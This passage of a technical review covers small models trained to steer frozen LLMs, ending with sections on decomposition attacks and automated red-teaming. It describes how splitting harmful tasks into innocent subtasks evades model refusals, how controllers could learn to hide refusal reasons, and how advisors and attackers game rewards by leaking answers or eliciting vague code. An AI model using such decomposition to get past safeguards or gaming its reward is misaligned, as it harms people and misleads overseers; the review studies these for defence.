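$$0.5 + 0.5 \cdot \frac{40 - \text{steps}}{40}.$$

Fixing an issue in 20 steps earns 0.75 and fixing it in 10 earns 0.875. Speed therefore matters much less than success, so an advisor has little to gain from rushing the agent and risking failure.

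Gemini 2.5 Flash alone needed 19.1 steps on average. The untrained advisor cut this to 13.7, but with the lower success rate mentioned above. With the trained advisor, the agent needed 14.4 steps and resolved 61.2% of the issues, as many as it did alone. In a typical piece of advice, the untrained advisor guessed at the cause of a bug and proposed code to fix it. For the same bug, the trained advisor gave a single command that searched the code for the relevant term. A weaker model can thus help a stronger one without diagnosing the bug, if it helps the agent find the right file quickly. But the training and test issues came from the same library, so the advisor may partly have learned how that library is organized.

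Asawa's team also tried letting the agent decide when to ask for advice. Frontier models hardly ever asked.

### Learning what a user wants

Preferences are the clearest case of knowledge that the larger model can't have. In one experiment, each person in the dataset secretly preferred reviews of a certain length. The advisor saw the person's name and the task, and the only information about the preference was the reward for the finished review:

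$$\frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{|\text{length} - \text{preferred length}|}{\text{preferred length}}}.$$

If someone wants a 10-word review, a 20-word review gets a reward of 0.5 and a 500-word review gets 0.02. Training changed the advisor's recommendation for Matei, who wanted 10 words, from 500–600 words to 8–10. Across three preference tasks, trained advisors brought GPT-5 to 85–100% of the maximum reward, while static prompt optimizers reached 40–60%.

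This comparison favors the advisor, because a static prompt is the same for everyone unless it contains a list of names and preferences. Asawa and colleagues therefore also gave the student such a list for 100 people. The student's average reward was 0.63, hardly better than the 0.62 without the list, while an advisor reached 0.85. Surprisingly, the student made little use of the list even though it contained the right number. A simple program that looked up the name and inserted only that person's preference would presumably do better than either the full list or the advisor, but somebody would first have to know the preferences, which the advisor worked out from scores.

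### Comparison with a static prompt

The main static method in these experiments is GEPA, in which a language model studies past attempts and rewrites a prompt. Asawa's team let GEPA use the reward as many times as the advisor's training did. In the table, the trained advisors for BFCL-v3 are the ones Agrawal's team trained with GRPO on outcomes alone.

| Task and frozen model | Alone | Untrained advisor | GEPA | Trained advisor |
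|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes, GPT-4.1 mini (% correct) | 64.8 | 52.0 | 58.4 | 76.8 |
| Kalamang, GPT-4o mini (chrF) | 33.1 | 33.2 | 33.0 | 45.8 |
| BFCL-v3, Gemini 3.7 Flash (% correct) | 57.8 | 56.1 | 59.4 | 61.4 |
| BFCL-v3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (% correct) | 54.9 | 54.2 | 58.0 | 58.9 |

The advantage over GEPA is large for translation, where useful advice differs from sentence to sentence and draws on more vocabulary than one prompt can easily hold. The advantage is small for tool use, and with Claude it is about as large as the variation between training runs. Outcome reward alone seems to be a weak signal in such long tasks. A better training method, AdviSD, raised the two BFCL-v3 scores to 67.8% and 63.1%.

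A static prompt can also fit one task too closely. Agrawal's team applied the prompts and advisors from BFCL-v3, unchanged, to four other tests of tool use. GEPA's prompts lowered Gemini's average from 74.5% to 72.3% and Claude's from 70.4% to 68.2%. The AdviSD advisors raised the original averages to 77.2% and 74.0%. An advisor can adjust its advice to a new task because it reads each input, while a static prompt still contains the instructions written for the old task.

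### Moving an advisor to a different model

Because the advice is ordinary text, an advisor can train with a cheap model and then work with an expensive one. The software advisor that trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced Gemini 3 Pro's average from 31.7 steps to 26.3, or by 17%, without lowering its success rate. The paper's abstract gives 24.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, but that is the reduction for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5 was already quick, and the same advisor saved it one step out of eight.

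How much an advisor helps a model it didn't train with depends on what that model already knows. The Kalamang advisor raised the score of GPT-4o mini, the model it trained with, by 12.7 points. It raised Claude 4.5 Haiku's score from 40.2 to 45.1 and GPT-5's only from 46.2 to 47.8. Preferences are different because no model knows them in advance. The review-length advisor raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average reward from 0.433 to 0.836. Some advice also seems specific to the model the advisor trained with. When Agrawal and colleagues swapped AdviSD advisors between Gemini and Claude, the advisors still helped, but less than those that had trained with the model they were advising.

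Liang and colleagues report the largest jump in scale. Their teacher, Inkling-Small, has 276 billion weights and trained beside a frozen copy of itself. Without further training, it raised the accuracy of Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion weights, by 11.5 percentage points on 96 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test. Some of the gain could come from an extra request for an answer. When the pair reached its reasoning limit, the software ended the reasoning and asked Kimi to answer, but Kimi had to finish without this request when it worked alone.

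### Strategies the frozen model can carry out

Lingam's team describe good advice in terms of executability. For an input $x$ and a message $m$, let $q(x,m)$ be the probability that the frozen model's output is good, for example that its code passes the tests. Executability is the average of this probability over the messages that the controller sends:

$$\alpha(x) = \sum_m \pi_\theta(m \mid x)\, q(x,m).$$

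On a task where outputs are simply right or wrong, this is the pair's overall success rate.

The team informally describes executability as the chance that the frozen model can follow the strategy faithfully, but the definition measures only success. If Haiku ignores a useless strategy and solves the problem anyway, executability is high.

Their main theorem limits how far the pair can fall behind a stronger model working alone. Let $V_L$ be the stronger model's expected total reward and $V_{\text{pair}}$ the pair's. For a task with $H$ steps and a reward of at most $R_{\max}$ per step, the theorem states that

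$$V_L - V_{\text{pair}} \;\le\; 2 H R_{\max}\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[1 - \alpha(x)\big],$$

where the average runs over the situations that the stronger model would encounter. In words, the gap is at most proportional to how often the frozen model fails to produce a good output. With one step, a maximum reward of 1 and an executability of 0.9, the pair can be at most 0.2 behind.

The proof assumes that whenever the frozen model's output is good, it has exactly the same distribution as the stronger model's output. This is a very strong assumption, and it makes the theorem almost obvious for one-step tasks. In those tasks, the pair behaves like the stronger model except in a share $1-\alpha$ of cases, so it can lose at most that share of the reward, and the theorem's factor of 2 is unnecessary.

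The inequality is false as stated for tasks with many steps, because one early mistake can ruin everything that follows. Suppose a task has ten steps worth one point each, and the stronger model always completes them all. If the pair has a 1% chance at each step of making a fatal mistake and earning nothing from that step on, it earns about 9.47 points on average. The gap is 0.53, but the formula allows at most $2 \times 10 \times 0.01 = 0.2$. Replacing $2H$ with $H^2$ makes the inequality correct. The error in the theorem doesn't affect the experiments in *ExecTune*, which all have a single step, but it would matter to anyone who relied on the theorem for long agent tasks.

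Training has two stages. First, Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives a problem with its solution and writes a strategy. Haiku tries to solve the problem with this strategy, and Sonnet revises the strategy if it fails. The small guide then learns to imitate the strategies that worked. Some of what the guide learns therefore comes from a model much stronger than Haiku, which helps explain how a small guide can improve a larger model.

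The second stage uses GRPO with the shaped reward

$$\tilde{R} = I \,\big(R + \beta + \gamma J - \kappa\,[-\Delta R]_+\big).$$

$I$ is 1 if the strategy has the required format and 0 if it doesn't. $R$ is the score of Haiku's answer, $J$ is a judging model's grade for the strategy between 0 and 1, and $\Delta R$ is the change in Haiku's expected score compared with working alone. The bracket $[-\Delta R]_+$ is the size of the drop if the expected score falls and 0 otherwise. Lingam and colleagues don't publish the weights, so the following example uses $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 1$ for a problem that Haiku solves 60% of the time alone.

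| Strategy | Haiku's result | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: success rises to 90%, grade 0.8 | correct | 1 + 0.1 + 0.4 − 0 | 1.5 |
| Malformed | correct | 0 × (...) | 0 |
| Harmful: success falls to 10%, grade 0.6 | wrong | 0 + 0.1 + 0.3 − 0.5 | −0.1 |

The malformed strategy scores zero even though Haiku answered correctly, because otherwise the guide could gradually stop following the format. The harmful strategy scores even lower here, but milder harm is penalized much less. With these weights, a strategy with the same grade that lowers Haiku's success rate only to 50% scores 0.8 on average.

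On GSM8K, the imitation stage raised Haiku's score with the guide from 73.46% to 81.05%, and the second stage raised it to 93.56%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90.90% alone. A guide that Lingam's team trained with the Advisor Models method reached 84.61%. That method doesn't include strategies from a stronger model, so the shaped reward alone doesn't explain the nine-point difference.

### When the advice contains the answer

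In early experiments, Asawa and colleagues saw advisors solve the problem themselves and pass the answer to the student, a behavior they called over-advising. On mathematics and tax questions, the advisor often wrote out a full solution, which the student repeated or changed slightly. In translation, it offered several complete translations, and the student picked one.

They argue that this isn't necessarily a problem, because the pair gets a specialist's results on the task while the larger model keeps its general abilities for everything else. This argument is reasonable if the only aim is a high score. But if the advisor can solve the task alone, the larger model is unnecessary for that task, and the result doesn't show that a weaker model can help a stronger one.

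*ExecTune* discourages leaked answers through the judging model, which sets $J$ to 0 when a strategy contains the final answer. Lingam's team write that this ensures that training doesn't reinforce such strategies even when Haiku succeeds, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. With the weights above, a leaked answer that Haiku copies correctly still earns $1 + 0.1 = 1.1$. An honest strategy with a grade of 0.8 that leaves Haiku's success rate unchanged earns 0.5 if Haiku fails. In a group with one such leak and three such failures, the leak has an advantage of 1.73, so training makes it more likely. On average, leaking earns more than the honest strategy if it raises the success rate by more than $\gamma J$, here 40 percentage points. This is most likely on hard problems that the guide can solve. The team mention an additional penalty as an alternative, which would work if it were large enough.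 Setting $I$ to 0 for leaked answers would also work, because it would remove the whole reward.

A judge must also decide what counts as a leak. A strategy that lists every calculation except the last addition doesn't contain the final answer, but it leaves Haiku almost nothing to do. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), which trains a model as a tutor, uses a stricter test. The judge rejects a conversation if the tutor gives the answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or lays out the whole solution so that only arithmetic remains. A hint phrased as a question can still be a leak, because a tutor who asks what you get when you factor out $x$ has already revealed the step. The judge must quote the offending passage, and the majority of three votes decides.

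The guide's own score is a more direct check, and on GSM8K it weakens the case for *ExecTune*. Before training, the guide, Qwen3-1.7B, solved 73.39% of the problems alone and Claude 3.5 Haiku solved 70.89%, so by this measure the guide was already the stronger model. Together, the untrained guide and Haiku solved 73.46%, almost the same as the guide alone, so Haiku may have added very little.

Lingam and colleagues don't report how well the trained guide does alone, which would settle the matter. A high score is plausible. Liang's team trained the same small model to solve competition mathematics, which is harder than GSM8K, and it reached 89.8% alone. The guide also reasons privately before it writes a strategy, so it could solve a problem there and pass on everything except the final number. If the trained guide scored about 93% alone, most of the improvement on GSM8K would come from the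 guide solving the problems itself.

The programming results are better evidence that a weaker model can help. On KodCode, the guide started 21 points below Claude 3 Haiku, and it would have had to improve from 47% to 84% to match the pair's score alone. A judge can also recognize a complete program more easily than a nearly finished calculation. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems not used in the training, Haiku scored 73.17% alone and the untrained guide scored 71.39%. After the guide's training, the pair scored 91.46%.

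## Steering over many steps and across several models

A controller that writes only once has to provide in advance everything the frozen model will need. If it can write again after seeing part of the work, it can correct a mistake, add nothing while things go well, or end an unproductive search. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built an early controller of this kind, Matryoshka, which had 8 billion weights and guided GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o mini through a task in several rounds. They trained it to prefer guidance that had led to success over guidance that had led to failure. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the success rate rose from 81.34% to 95.52%. The final version appeared as *Matryoshka Pilot* (2025).

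The training loop stays the same, but each message now depends on a history $h_t$, which contains the input, the earlier messages and everything the frozen model has done so far. If the controller sends $T$ messages and the run ends with score $R$, the derivative of the expected reward becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m_t \mid h_t)\Big].$$

The same $R$ multiplies every term in the sum, so all the messages in a run get equal credit, as they did for the advisors that Agrawal's team trained.

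### Which message earned the reward

Credit assignment means working out how much each step contributed to a final result. *TRACE* (2026) points out that a final score helps little with this, because it ranks whole runs and not the steps within them.

A controller can still learn from such a score. Pointless messages turn up about as often in failed runs as in successful ones, so the credit and blame they receive eventually cancel out. But this can take many runs. If a good third message raises the success rate from 45% to 55%, scores of 0 and 1 vary so much that the trainer needs about 200 runs with the message and 200 without it before the difference is twice its standard error. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that the problem gets worse as interactions get longer.

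Several methods therefore score the steps separately. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes training with a judging model that grades each turn, or with a critic, a second network that estimates how good each turn was. The critic may see information the acting model doesn't have. These grades arrive sooner than the final score, but they are estimates, and a controller can learn to exploit their errors.

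### Steering a model while it thinks

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and they often continue after finding the solution. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (Xia, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACTS, a method that trains a controller with 4 billion weights to intervene at every step of this reasoning, where a step is roughly a paragraph.

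The controller receives the question, the reasoning so far and the percentage of a token budget that remains. It chooses one of seven strategies (understand, plan, execute, explore, check, summarize or conclude) and writes the first few words of the next step, such as "Wait, let me verify" for a check. The frozen reasoner continues from those words, which appear in its reasoning without the strategy's name or any label showing that another model wrote them. Companies with closed models mostly hide the raw reasoning, so the method is mainly useful for open models.

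To teach the controller the format, Xia's team split mathematical reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, into steps. Another model labeled each step with a strategy and copied its opening phrase. Filtering left 5,768 traces, which the team turned into 17,277 training examples by pretending that the same reasoning had taken place under different budgets. From these, the controller learned to predict the next strategy and phrase.

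It then trained with GRPO against a frozen reasoner with 7 billion weights. If $b$ is the share of the budget left at the end, which is negative when the pair has overspent, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \alpha \min(b, 0) & \text{if the answer is correct,} \\ -\alpha\,|b| & \text{if it is wrong,} \end{cases}$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$ and no penalty within 10% of the budget. A correct answer within budget scores 1, and one that takes 40% more tokens than allowed scores 0.8. A wrong answer with 60% of the budget unspent scores −0.3.

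The method is meant to save tokens, but it penalizes unused ones so that the controller doesn't avoid exceeding the budget by stopping early on hard questions. When Xia's team removed this penalty, the controller and reasoner stopped after about 5,500 tokens on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, even with budgets of 10,000 or more. At a budget of about 10,000, accuracy was 46.7%, compared with 60.0% with the penalty. When the reasoner can't solve a question, however, the penalty encourages the controller to use up the budget. The reward also gives no bonus for finishing a correct answer early, so the savings depend heavily on the budget that the user sets.

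All the controller's messages in a run share one score. To reduce the noise, the team had the reasoner always pick its most likely token during training, so that differences in score came from the controller.

| Test (7-billion-weight reasoner) | Accuracy alone (%) | Accuracy with ACTS (%) | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.6 | 85.2 | −57% |
| AMC | 83.1 | 79.8 | −43% |
| OlympiadBench | 59.6 | 58.1 | −51% |
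| AIME24 | 51.3 | 60.0 | −37% |
| GPQA Diamond | 38.9 | 46.8 | −48% |

The token counts include the controller's own. Accuracy rose on the two hardest tests and fell on the other three, most of all on the easiest. The budget for MATH-500 was only 1,580 tokens, little more than a third of what the reasoner used alone, which probably explains much of the fall on that test. The gain on AIME24 is 13 more correct answers in 150 attempts at 30 problems. The 60.0% accuracy is the best result among the five budgets reported for this test, and a budget a quarter larger gave 58.0%. Imitation alone had already raised accuracy to 56.7%, so reinforcement learning contributed the smaller part of the gain.

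The result on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is more interesting because the controller had trained only on mathematics. Xia and colleagues found that the reasoner's wrong attempts on these questions tended to be much longer than its correct ones, and they think steering keeps it from getting lost. Steering raised the score of a smaller reasoner, with 1.5 billion weights, from 18.2% to 30.1%. Random guessing among four options would get 25%, so this reasoner must often have failed to give a usable answer without steering, and some of the gain may come from making it finish.

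The same controller, without retraining, cut Qwen3-8B's token use by 20–37% and lowered its accuracy by at most 2.7 points. The team estimates that the controller and reasoner together needed about 74% as much computation as the reasoner alone when the reasoner had 7 or 8 billion weights, but 99% as much with the smallest reasoner, which is smaller than its controller. This estimate counts only the tokens the models write. The controller also has to read everything the reasoner writes, so the real saving is smaller.

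### A small model that assigns the work

A controller can also divide a task among several frozen models. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights to do this at the Japanese company Sakana AI. The frozen models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and several open models.

The Conductor writes a whole plan before any worker starts. The plan consists of three lists of equal length, which give the worker for each step, its subtask in ordinary language, and the earlier answers it may see. For one programming problem, the plan was in essence this:

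| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | model 2 | model 0 |
| Subtask | develop an efficient algorithm | implement it in Python |
| Earlier answers it sees | none | all |

A plan can have up to five steps, and the last worker's output is the final answer. With these lists, the Conductor can have several workers attempt a problem independently and another compare their answers, or pass one draft from worker to worker.

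The reward is 0 if software can't read the plan, 0.5 if the plan is readable but the answer is wrong, and 1 if the answer is correct. The half point matters only while the Conductor is learning the format. Once every plan in a group is readable, GRPO's normalization gives the same advantages for scores of 0.5 and 1 as for 0 and 1. Training took 200 updates, each with 64 plans for each of four questions, or 51,200 plans in all. That is roughly 150,000 calls to the workers if those plans averaged three steps, as the trained Conductor's do.

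| Test | Conductor (%) | Best single worker (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 99.4 | 99.0 (GPT-5) |
| MMLU | 94.1 | 93.5 (GPT-5) |
| RLPR | 44.75 | 42.20 (GPT-5) |
| LiveCodeBench | 83.93 | 82.90 (GPT-5) |
| AIME25 | 93.3 | 90.8 (GPT-5) |
| BigCodeBench | 37.86 | 37.51 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.5 | 84.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

The Conductor averaged 77.27%, compared with 74.78% for GPT-5, the best worker overall. Using the best worker for each test would give an average of about 75.8%, so a little over half of the Conductor's lead must come from something other than knowing which model suits which test. Some of the differences are tiny, such as on AIME25, where the lead is less than one problem out of 30.

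The Conductor's lead is larger when each worker is limited to 4,096 tokens and minimal private reasoning, as in training. Under these limits, the Conductor averaged 72.35% on four tests, and Gemini, the best worker, averaged 64.14%. Some of this gap comes from the extra tokens available to the Conductor, because each step in a three-step plan has its own 4,096-token limit. With five times the limit, Gemini averaged 67.60%.

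Nielsen's team also trained a Conductor with 3 billion weights. It learned to favor the same workers as the larger version but did worse on LiveCodeBench, and the team attributes the difference to how well each version writes subtasks. This is some evidence that the wording of subtasks matters as well as the choice of worker.

The basic Conductor writes its plan before any worker runs, so it can't react to a bad result. In an extension, it can name itself as a worker, read the results of its first plan and write another. This raised its average on three tests from 61.93% to 63.00%. About two-thirds of the gain came from BigCodeBench, where it switched to Claude and Gemini after GPT-5 did badly. In training, the team multiplied the first round's rewards by 0.25 to divide credit between the two plans, which is a crude method.

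### The Fugu service

Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two commercial systems built on this research. The faster one, Fugu, is a router rather than a controller, because it only picks a worker for each request and writes no text for the worker. Its training avoids the problem of crediting individual turns because Sakana creates many slightly different versions of the router's weights, runs each on whole tasks, and combines the versions that succeed most often.

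Fugu-Ultra uses the Conductor's method with newer workers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It beat all three on seven of eleven tests, tied with the best on one and lost to the best on three. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, it scored 73.7%, compared with 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. The workers' scores are those reported by their developers where available, so the testing conditions may differ.

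When workers use software tools, Fugu-Ultra hides each worker's actions from the others in the same plan, unless the plan grants access. Sakana AI says that otherwise the first worker would set the direction and the rest would follow it. The customer sees none of this, since "you simply call one model", as Sakana AI writes in *Sakana Fugu*.

### Who is responsible for a divided task

In the Conductor's system, the model that writes the instructions is much weaker than the models that carry them out, and it decides how much information they get. This matters if the task is harmful. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines a decomposition attack as a user splitting a harmful goal into requests that achieve it only together. A controller can produce the same split by dividing up the work, without anyone intending it.

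Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, studied how computer-use agents handle requests that sound innocent but lead to harm in context. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did something harmful in 73.0% of the tasks when it worked alone, and in 92.7% when GPT-5 divided the work into subtasks for it. This failure can therefore happen even when the planner is not a weak model.

The team then took 43 tasks that Claude had refused alone but not in the divided system. Claude caused harm in 27.9% of them when given the original request again, in 79.1% when given GPT-5's complete list of subtasks, and in 86.1% when it first tried to work out the user's request from the subtasks and then acted on its reconstruction. Because the team chose tasks where dividing the request had already prevented a refusal, these rates don't measure how common the problem is. But they do show that the division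 removed something Claude needed in order to refuse, and that Claude couldn't recover it even from the complete list of subtasks.

Almost all the refusals in the divided system came from the planner, before it had delegated anything. It refused 5 of 80 tasks when it had to hand out very small steps, and 15 when it handed over the whole task as one instruction.

In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave six models openly harmful tasks, first alone and then in pairs where a principal could delegate to a subordinate. DeepSeek-V3.2 fully complied with 30.6% of the tasks alone. When it filled both roles, the subordinate fully carried out its instructions in 77.6% of the tasks. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate fell from 20.4% alone to 4.1% in a pair, mostly because the principal refused.

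The comparison exaggerates the effect of delegation. Only the principals were under pressure to complete the task, and without that pressure DeepSeek's figure was 46.9%. The measure also counts tasks where the subordinate fully carries out an instruction even if the principal has already removed the harmful part. GPT-5 as principal passed on harmful intent in 2% of tasks, but its subordinate was counted as fully executing 36.7%. The increase for DeepSeek is probably real, because it passed on the harmful intent in 65% of tasks.

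Nielsen's team trained the Conductor on mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and there is no sign that it learned to get around refusals. But its reward could lead it to do so. If a worker refuses a subtask, the final answer will usually be wrong and the plan earns a reward of 0.5. A plan that makes the subtask sound more innocent, or gives the worker less context, may earn 1. Training on tasks that workers sometimes refuse would therefore favor plans that hide the reason for refusing.

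A model can't pay damages, so responsibility has to fall on people. A user who knowingly asks for something harmful bears some of it, and so does a company whose model carries out a subtask that is plainly harmful in itself. When each subtask looks harmless, the company that runs the controller bears the most responsibility, because it chose the reward and is the only party that can see the request, the plan and every worker's output.

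The evidence needed to assign responsibility can also get lost. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records which agent called an outside service but not which agent assigned the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes a permanent record of who delegated what to whom. It also proposes that at certain points in a long chain, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask a human for new authority. An agent can accept liability only if some company will answer for it, so in practice liability under this rule also falls on the operator.

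An operator could also stop relying on its weakest model to notice harm. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) concludes that a system's safety depends on its weakest agent rather than its strongest. In a system like the Conductor's, a stronger model could read the user's original request and the complete plan before any worker starts. This would add one call per task, but Ding's results suggest that models refuse more often when they see the whole task.

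## Automated red-teaming: a controller rewarded for causing failures

Suppose a model has to keep a PIN secret, and it does so 99% of the time after message A, 97% after message B and 60% after message C. An advisor rewarded when the PIN stays secret learns to send A, while an attacker rewarded when it leaks learns to send C.

The model's developer needs to know about C even if ordinary users would almost never send it, because somebody who wants the PIN will look for it. If an attacker finds C, the developer knows the model leaks the PIN at least 40% of the time under attack. If the attacker finds nothing, a better one might still succeed.

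People are good at red-teaming, but they are slow. Developers also need attacks as training data, and *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing collections are too small for this. A model trained on them soon learns their particular patterns and stays vulnerable to anyone who adapts. A trained attacker model can keep supplying new attacks.

### Early automated attackers

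In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated the search for prompts that elicit harmful answers. According to *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025), one language model wrote prompts, the target answered them, and a classifier flagged harmful answers. In some versions, reinforcement learning then improved the model that wrote the prompts.

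These early attackers produced little variety. In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) addressed this by giving the attacker extra reward for prompts that differed from earlier ones. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) also aimed for diverse and effective attacks, using automatically generated rewards and reinforcement learning over several steps. Wallace's team, at OpenAI, argue that previous work either used untrained attackers or trained attackers on narrow goals in a few settings.

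### Success, diversity and validity

A useful attacker must meet three requirements: success, diversity and validity. Its messages must cause the specified failure, and the attack success rate measures how often they do. It must find different kinds of attack, even for the same goal. It must use only the access a real attacker would have, and the failures it causes must be real rather than mistakes by the scorer.

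Rewarding only success discourages diverse attacks. If one attack succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%, the controller maximizes its reward by always sending the first, although the developer would want to fix both weaknesses. GRPO also provides no training signal when every attack in a group succeeds, so those groups don't train the controller to try anything else.

Penalizing the controller for drifting from its original version preserves some variety. For a penalty of strength $\beta$, Yun's team give the best possible controller as

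$$\pi^*(m) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(m)\, e^{r(m)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(m)$ is the probability that the original version sends message $m$, and $r(m)$ is the message's average score. Suppose the original version is equally likely to send the two attacks above. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best controller sends the better attack $e^{1} \approx 2.7$ times as often as the other. With $\beta = 0.01$, it sends it $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as often. And if two attacks work equally well but the original version wrote one of them a thousand times as often, the best controller does too. The penalty preserves old habits, which doesn't help to find rare attacks.

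Novelty rewards help only if they measure the right kind of difference between prompts. The usual measure turns each prompt into a vector representing its meaning and compares the angles between vectors. Yun and colleagues found that attackers could score well on this measure while nearly all their prompts fell into a few categories of harm. Three sample prompts from one such attacker were rewordings of a single request for private information. The team therefore also measured how often two prompts belonged to different categories.

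A controller's attacks are less likely to be valid when breaking the rules is easier than finding a real weakness. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes an early controller trained to make other models write malware. The scorer checked only whether the reply contained code, because no program can reliably tell malware from legitimate software. The controller learned to ask vaguely for a script for security purposes, which often produced some code and earned the full reward.

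An attacker can also put the harmful content into its own message and ask the target to translate it. The target then repeats something harmful but gives the attacker nothing new. Wallace's team reject such attacks outright. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *There are Levels to It*, whose attacker holds a conversation over several turns, use subtraction instead:

$$\text{reward} = \text{harm in the reply} - \text{harm in the attacker's message}.$$

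If a harmless-looking message with a harm score of 0.1 leads to a reply with a score of 0.9, the attacker's reward is 0.8. If the message itself scores 0.9, the reward for the same reply is zero. Subtracting the message's score also trains the attacker to write messages that a filter is less likely to catch.

### Retraining the target between rounds

Active Attacks, a method from Yun's team, makes attacks more diverse by changing the target instead of the reward. An attacker with 1.5 billion weights trains against a fixed target and collects the prompts that work. The team then trains the target to refuse those prompts, resets the attacker to its original weights and starts again. The old attacks no longer earn a reward, so the reset attacker has to find new ones. Diversity stopped rising after about five rounds, and the extra work added only 6% to the training time.

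The team compared Active Attacks with the best earlier method, a GFlowNet, which trains the attacker to match the formula above and can learn from stored attacks. They trained one copy of the target to refuse the GFlowNet's attacks and another to refuse those from Active Attacks, then tested each method on the copy trained against the other. Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time, and the GFlowNet 0.07%.

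The new method's attacks covered nearly everything the GFlowNet found, but the reverse wasn't true. The paper's abstract describes this as an improvement from 0.07% to 31.28%, or more than 400 times, but the two figures come from different attackers facing different targets, so the difference between them doesn't measure an improvement.

Training on the attacks also helped protect other models. Yun and colleagues collected 1,024 prompts against the small target and used them to train nine models with 3 to 70 billion weights. These models then resisted at least 97% of the test attacks. When trained on the GFlowNet's prompts instead, they resisted between 56% and nearly 100%, depending on the model.

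The automated methods under comparison generated all these test attacks, so the results don't show how the models would do against human attackers. Some of the prompts counted as successful attacks are ordinary moral questions about prejudice or violence, and a model that learns to refuse them becomes less useful. The team checked that the target kept its general abilities on six standard tests, but those tests don't measure refusals of innocent questions.

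### Attacking for goals it never trained on

Padmakumar's team at NVIDIA wanted an attacker that could pursue any goal a user describes in plain language. For each training goal, a large model wrote specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and five yes-or-no questions for judging whether an attack had worked. The team then used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B as the attacker on this data, with a reward of 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one and −0.2 for output in the wrong format.

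The best version succeeded 85% of the time on the goals it had trained on, compared with 34% for the untrained model. On new goals, the figures were 29% and 21%, so training helped there too, but much less. Most of the training goals concerned offensive content, while the new goals concerned code, such as malware or programs that import packages that don't exist. The team also scored the new goals differently, using fixed detection programs instead of a judging model, so the two pairs of figures aren't directly comparable. On some new goals, every attack scored zero because the examples had drifted away from what the detector was built to detect.

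The team saw little cheating in this version, which they credit to the varied goals and scoring questions. But training had slightly reduced the diversity of successful attacks, so the team added a reward for diversity. In one run, the attacks became more varied and succeeded more often on new goals, though slightly less often on the old ones. When the team added the same reward to their best configuration, training collapsed and the attacker hardly ever succeeded.

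They have no explanation for the collapse. The extra reward may have contributed, because it measured how much each attack differed from a fixed set of attacks written by the untrained model. A controller could score well by writing something unusual that didn't work, or by repeating one unusual message. The two rewards also had equal weight, and the team lacked the computing power to try other combinations.

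### When the defender learns too

Self-play goes further than Active Attacks by making the retraining of the target part of the same process. If $f_\phi(x,m)$ is the probability that a defender with weights $\phi$ fails after message $m$, the two models pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

$$\min_\phi \max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_m \pi_\theta(m \mid x)\, f_\phi(x,m)\Big].$$

Because the defender is no longer frozen, repeating one attack eventually stops working, even without a diversity reward. The attack success rate also becomes harder to interpret, because a fall during training may mean that the defender has improved or that the attacker has become worse. Researchers can tell these apart only by testing each model against saved versions of the other.

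The formula also has a bad solution, in which the defender refuses everything. Self-play systems therefore also reward the defender for being helpful. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the defender −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for a reply that is both safe and helpful.

TriPlay-RL trains an attacker, a defender and an evaluator that grades them, one after another in repeated rounds. The attacker must rewrite harmful requests without changing their meaning. It attacks several models at once and is penalized when a successful attack resembles earlier ones. Tan and colleagues tested the method without the penalty, without training the other two models, and without either. They measured diversity, with higher scores being better.

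| Attacker's training | Diversity | Success against Nemotron-Nano-8B (%) | Success against Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others also train, with penalty | 0.588 | 85.4 | 6.6 |
| Others also train, no penalty | 0.514 | 90.9 | 6.0 |
| Others stay fixed, with penalty | 0.156 | 95.1 | 2.8 |
| Others stay fixed, no penalty | 0.004 | 98.2 | 0.2 |

Training the other models increased diversity far more than the penalty did. The attacker with neither kept repeating the same templates, yet it had the highest success rate against the weaker target, Nemotron. Against Llama it succeeded only 0.2% of the time, although the paper's text gives 2.8%. A developer who tested only on Nemotron would therefore have picked the worst attacker of the four. Even the best attacker succeeded against Llama only 6.6% of the time, so variety alone didn't make it strong.

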